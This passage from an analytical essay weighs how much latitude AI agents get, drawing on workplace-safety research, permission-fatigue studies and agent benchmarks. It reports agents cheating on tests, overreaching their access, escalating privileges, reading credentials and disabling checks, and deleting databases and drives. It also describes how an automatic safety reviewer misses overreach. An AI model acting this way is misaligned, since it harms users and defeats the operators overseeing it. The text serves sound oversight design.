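Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, found both problems in a squadron of the Royal Netherlands Air Force. Twelve interviews produced 33 situations in which the squadron's goals conflicted, and in 22 of them staff had developed their own routine. For example, requesting land for an exercise involved a lot of paperwork and took at least two weeks, so staff put the necessary information on a single page. Twenty of the 22 routines achieved the squadron's goals, but 12 broke a rule, and seven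 of those were invisible outside the squadron. The researchers judged three of the rule-breaking routines slightly riskier than the official method and two safer. They found evidence that staff had tested only one of the 22 for new risks. The ratings rely on accounts from people who used the routines, so they are weak evidence about rare accidents.

Both groups of researchers want to combine the models. Hale and Borys propose that the people who follow a rule help write it, then update it in regular discussions with their supervisors. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues recommend "freedom-in-a-frame", in which people may knowingly depart from a rule within set bounds, explain why, and review the departure afterwards.

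### Whether the case for trusting skilled people covers agents

Hale, Borys and Adams write in *Safety regulation* that people who have to turn a general safety goal into specific actions need time, motivation, competence and authority. Agents usually have enough time, and a company can give them authority.

Language-model agents have broad general knowledge but know little about the particular workplace. An agent without lasting memory also cannot learn whether yesterday's shortcut caused trouble, whereas a nurse who skips a check can see what happens to the patient. In this respect agents are like well-read newcomers, and newcomers benefit most from detailed rules.

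The analogy between agents and people is weakest on motivation. An agent has no personal stake in the outcome and isn't accountable for it, and its training may discourage caution. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) attributes coding agents' excessive persistence to training that rewards finished tasks. However, a personal stake can also lead people to hide what they do, whereas the harness can log every action an agent takes.

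I think only half of the argument for model 2 carries over to agents. Procedures can't cover everything because the world is too varied, and this is true whoever does the work. The claim that the worker's judgement will fill the gap needs separate evidence for an agent. That evidence is easy to collect, because an analyst can test an agent on the same obstacle 100 times, which would be impossible with a nurse.

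### Limiting the route, the tools or the damage

The tightest design is a fixed sequence of steps in which the model only fills in content, such as the amount on an invoice. Hale and colleagues explain that the more closely rules specify actions, the more exceptions arise, and that following the rules can sometimes be dangerous. If a supplier sends a credit note, the sequence might stop, or it might treat the credit note as an invoice and pay it. Developers can add a branch for credit notes and another for the next exception, but the program then keeps growing, as a rule book does. Fixed sequences are best for work where exceptions are rare and mistakes would be serious.

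Developers can instead let the agent choose how to do the task but limit its tools. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave agents programming tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so they could pass only by cheating. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, but some still wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents did worse on ordinary tasks.

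A tool may also have more access than its owner realises. Wang and colleagues describe an agent at the company PocketOS that used an access token issued for managing internet domains. The token also allowed the agent to delete live data, and it deleted the company's database and all its backups in about nine seconds. Even tools with accurate limits can be harmful in combination, for example when an agent can both edit supplier records and make small payments. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

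A third design allows any action that someone can undo. This works only if the action doesn't destroy what is needed to undo it. While clearing one project's cache, Google's Antigravity agent deleted a whole section of the user's drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Another agent, exploring a booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore their place. Wang and colleagues conclude that reversibility depends on what the agent has permission to do, and that designers can't add it afterwards.

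A FRAM model also shows how long people have to undo a change, because they must notice it before the next function uses the output. Someone can correct a supplier's account number in a minute at noon, but once the payment run uses it at five o'clock, correcting the record no longer brings the money back.

A sandbox avoids the deadline by keeping trial changes away from live systems. Anoop Deoras of Amazon Web Services told Lichtenberg (2026, *‘We may be flying blind’*) that an agent without a sandbox will either be too conservative or take risky actions. But a sandbox can't reproduce some things, such as how a real supplier reacts to an email.

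### Why approval becomes routine

Another option is to require a person's approval before certain actions. If one request in 500 is dangerous, someone who approves everything without reading is right 99.8% of the time and gets back to work sooner. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, and 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Interviewees blamed familiarity, the number of requests and deadlines.

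*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. In its example, a reviewer with five requests reads each one, but a reviewer approving a 300th routine action is likely to approve a malicious one too. More oversight can therefore give a worse result, although the paper only modelled this effect and did not test it on people.

Requests for permission can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. A request to run a set-up script, for instance, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

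Asking less often does not solve the problem by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group approved each action, another relied on a model to review them, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

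The group with standing rules received 10.9 requests on average, compared with 18 for the group that approved each action, but it blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and they then approved most of the overreach. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval. Fatigue probably doesn't explain the difference, since the group with standing rules had fewer requests. The designs differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a company should not count an "ask" rule as a limit unless it knows how people answer.

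Anthropic has a second model review its coding agent's actions. In the company's experiment, where paid testers rarely refused dangerous commands, the automatic check Anthropic now uses by default blocked 89% of the same commands. The check did somewhat worse on real cases. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped during employees' work, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In the missed cases, the check usually detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

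The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence its review. The reviewing model may still miss the same problems as the agent. Anthropic recommends careful human review for changes to high-stakes infrastructure.

Human approval is more useful when requests are few and describe what will change and whether anyone can reverse it. Reviewers should also be able to do more than approve or refuse. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents has one setting for simple confirmation and another that lets a person change the details or add information before the agent acts. Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer should not be someone who benefits from approving the agent's work. An accountant waiting for a figure due at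 nine o'clock, for example, is a poor choice to approve the shortcut that produces it.

### Why an agent needs a way to stop

Each restriction removes a possible way to do the task. If no permitted way is left and the agent has no acceptable way to stop, it can only keep trying until its budget runs out, falsely claim success or break a restriction. Safety researchers of almost every school want workers to be able to stop a job they consider unsafe, and agents need a similar option.

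Chen and colleagues tested this with eight models and 102 programming tasks, to which they added 12 kinds of fault. In one run, an agent had to fix a bug in a folder that only an administrator could change. By the fifth step, the system had refused its edit, and the agent had checked who owned the folder and failed to change the permissions. This was enough to show that it needed a person's help, but it carried on. It tried to gain administrator rights and read protected credentials, disabled the failing test, and stopped only when it had used all 80 steps.

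Agents could already finish honestly by marking their work as unverified. The researchers then added a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The table covers faults that needed outside help.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average calls after the agent had enough evidence to stop | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that reached the limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
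| Runs with an unsafe request after that point | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Some of the improvement in safety may come from shorter runs, because an agent that stops early has fewer chances to misbehave. But later calls fell by 55% and the share of unsafe runs fell by 83%, so shorter runs could explain the whole improvement only if agents misbehave mainly late in a run. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instructions.

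*ImpossibleBench* found a similar effect with a simpler exit, a phrase the agent could use to end the run and flag the task for a person. This exit reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. An exit complements other measures, such as shielding the agent from pressure and restating limits that are no longer in its context.

An agent given an exit may use it too early or fail to use it when needed. In ten of Chen and colleagues' runs, agents stopped when the fault would have cleared after another attempt or two. Nine of these runs involved GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success on tasks with temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Qwen3-Coder-30B used the exit in only 19.7% of the runs that needed it. On a separate set of tasks, reminding the model of the evidence it had already collected raised its handover rate from 16.3%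 to 42.5%.

Nearly all the handover reports named the obstacle and the help required, but 35.7% did not fully describe what the agent had already done and checked. A report form should have a field for this, because otherwise the person taking over will have to work it out from the logs.

Users also need a way to tell the agent how far a refusal extends. After one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach complied with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach. For example, "don't attempt anything that needs my password" rules out other ways of getting the password that "don't read my password file" would still allow. Anthropic's system instructs a blocked agent to look for a safer method and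 not to evade the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person.

### When improvising pays

In an invented example, an agent performs a task 1,000 times, and an obstacle blocks 80 of the runs. If the agent always asks for help, each question takes a person 20 minutes. If it may improvise freely, it resolves 56 of the 80 by itself, which saves 56 × 20 = 1,120 minutes. It still has to ask in the other 24, and in four of those it has already made a harmful change. If *H* is the average cost of a harmful change in minutes, improvising pays when

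4H < 1,120, so H < 280

| Harmful change | Cost of each | Cost of all four | Result per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edit that someone can undo | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | Saves 1,080 minutes |
| Break-even point | 280 minutes | 1,120 minutes | No difference |
| A deleted database that staff restore from a backup | 780 minutes | 3,120 minutes | Loses 2,000 minutes |

The break-even point is uncertain because it is based on four harmful changes in 80 blocked runs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 12%, which puts the break-even point between about 710 and 115 minutes. Across that range, letting the agent act is worth the risk of a reversible edit but not of a deleted database.

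The calculation is least useful for rare, very large losses. Suppose that losing a database and all its backups would set five people back three weeks, or 36,000 minutes of work in total. One such loss would cancel the time saved in about 32,000 runs. To be 95% confident that the loss happens less than once in 32,000 runs, the analyst would need about 96,000 runs without one. Testing only blocked runs would reduce the number to about 7,700, but that is still more than most teams could manage, and it is much easier to take away the agent's ability to delete the backups.

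The sum also doesn't show who is harmed. The team that uses the agent saves the time, while the harm may fall on someone else, such as the stranger who lost a place on the waiting list. The 56 questions the agent no longer asks also gave operators chances to practise and to learn what was going wrong. The harm rate may not stay at four in 80 if workarounds accumulate. But asking also has a drawback that the sum leaves out, since people who answer 80 similar questions may stop reading them.

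The company can vary its policy across the 80 cases. If 40 of the 56 successful improvisations needed only edits that could be undone, allowing only such edits would save 800 minutes, or 71% of the time saved by all 56, without putting the database at risk.

### Setting latitude function by function

Some developers already vary latitude in this way. Anthropic's coding agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because people can review the edits in the project's version history. Most other actions go to the automatic reviewer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews each step himself when the work affects other teams.

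For each function the agent performs, the analyst first rehearses restoring the previous state to check whether someone can do it and how long it takes, because a backup that nobody has restored may not work. The analyst then follows the function's couplings in the FRAM model to see who uses the output and how soon, which gives the deadline for undoing a mistake. The agent should have less latitude in a function with many couplings, or with one that acts within seconds, than in an isolated function.

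Next, the analyst uses the takeover checks to judge whether the operator could take over. If not, it would be better to restrict the agent to actions that can be undone until the operator has had more practice. Adding an approval step is a poor remedy, because someone who can no longer do the work will also struggle to judge a request to do it differently.

The table applies these questions to the invented agent that gets invoices paid, assuming that its operators could still do the work themselves.

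| Function | Can someone undo it? | What depends on it? | Latitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| To read invoices and records | Nothing to undo | The agent's next step | Free within the folders it needs |
| To draft a payment | Yes, until someone sends it | The payment | Free, with every change logged |
| To change a supplier's account number | Yes, until the next payment | All later payments and the bank's check | A person confirms the number with the supplier |
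| To send a payment | Perhaps not | The supplier and the company's cash | Fixed sequence, with a manager's approval above €5,000 per invoice |

The limit applies to the whole invoice so that the agent can't avoid it by splitting a payment. Every function also needs a way for the agent to stop and report what it tried, what it changed and what it has not checked. If the agent repeatedly runs into the same limit, Hale and colleagues' advice on workplace rules is useful. They recommend finding out whether the problem lies with the rule or with whoever is supposed to follow it.

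When the model changes, the company should repeat the tests with obstacles before keeping the old settings. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the same exit reduced the share of runs that reached the limit by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5 and by less than one point for Qwen3-Coder-30B. A new model may warrant more latitude in one function and less in another. Until the results are in, the new model can work only in a sandbox or with actions that can be undone. The company should also review a function's latitude when its couplings change, for example when another team starts paying suppliers from the records the agent edits.
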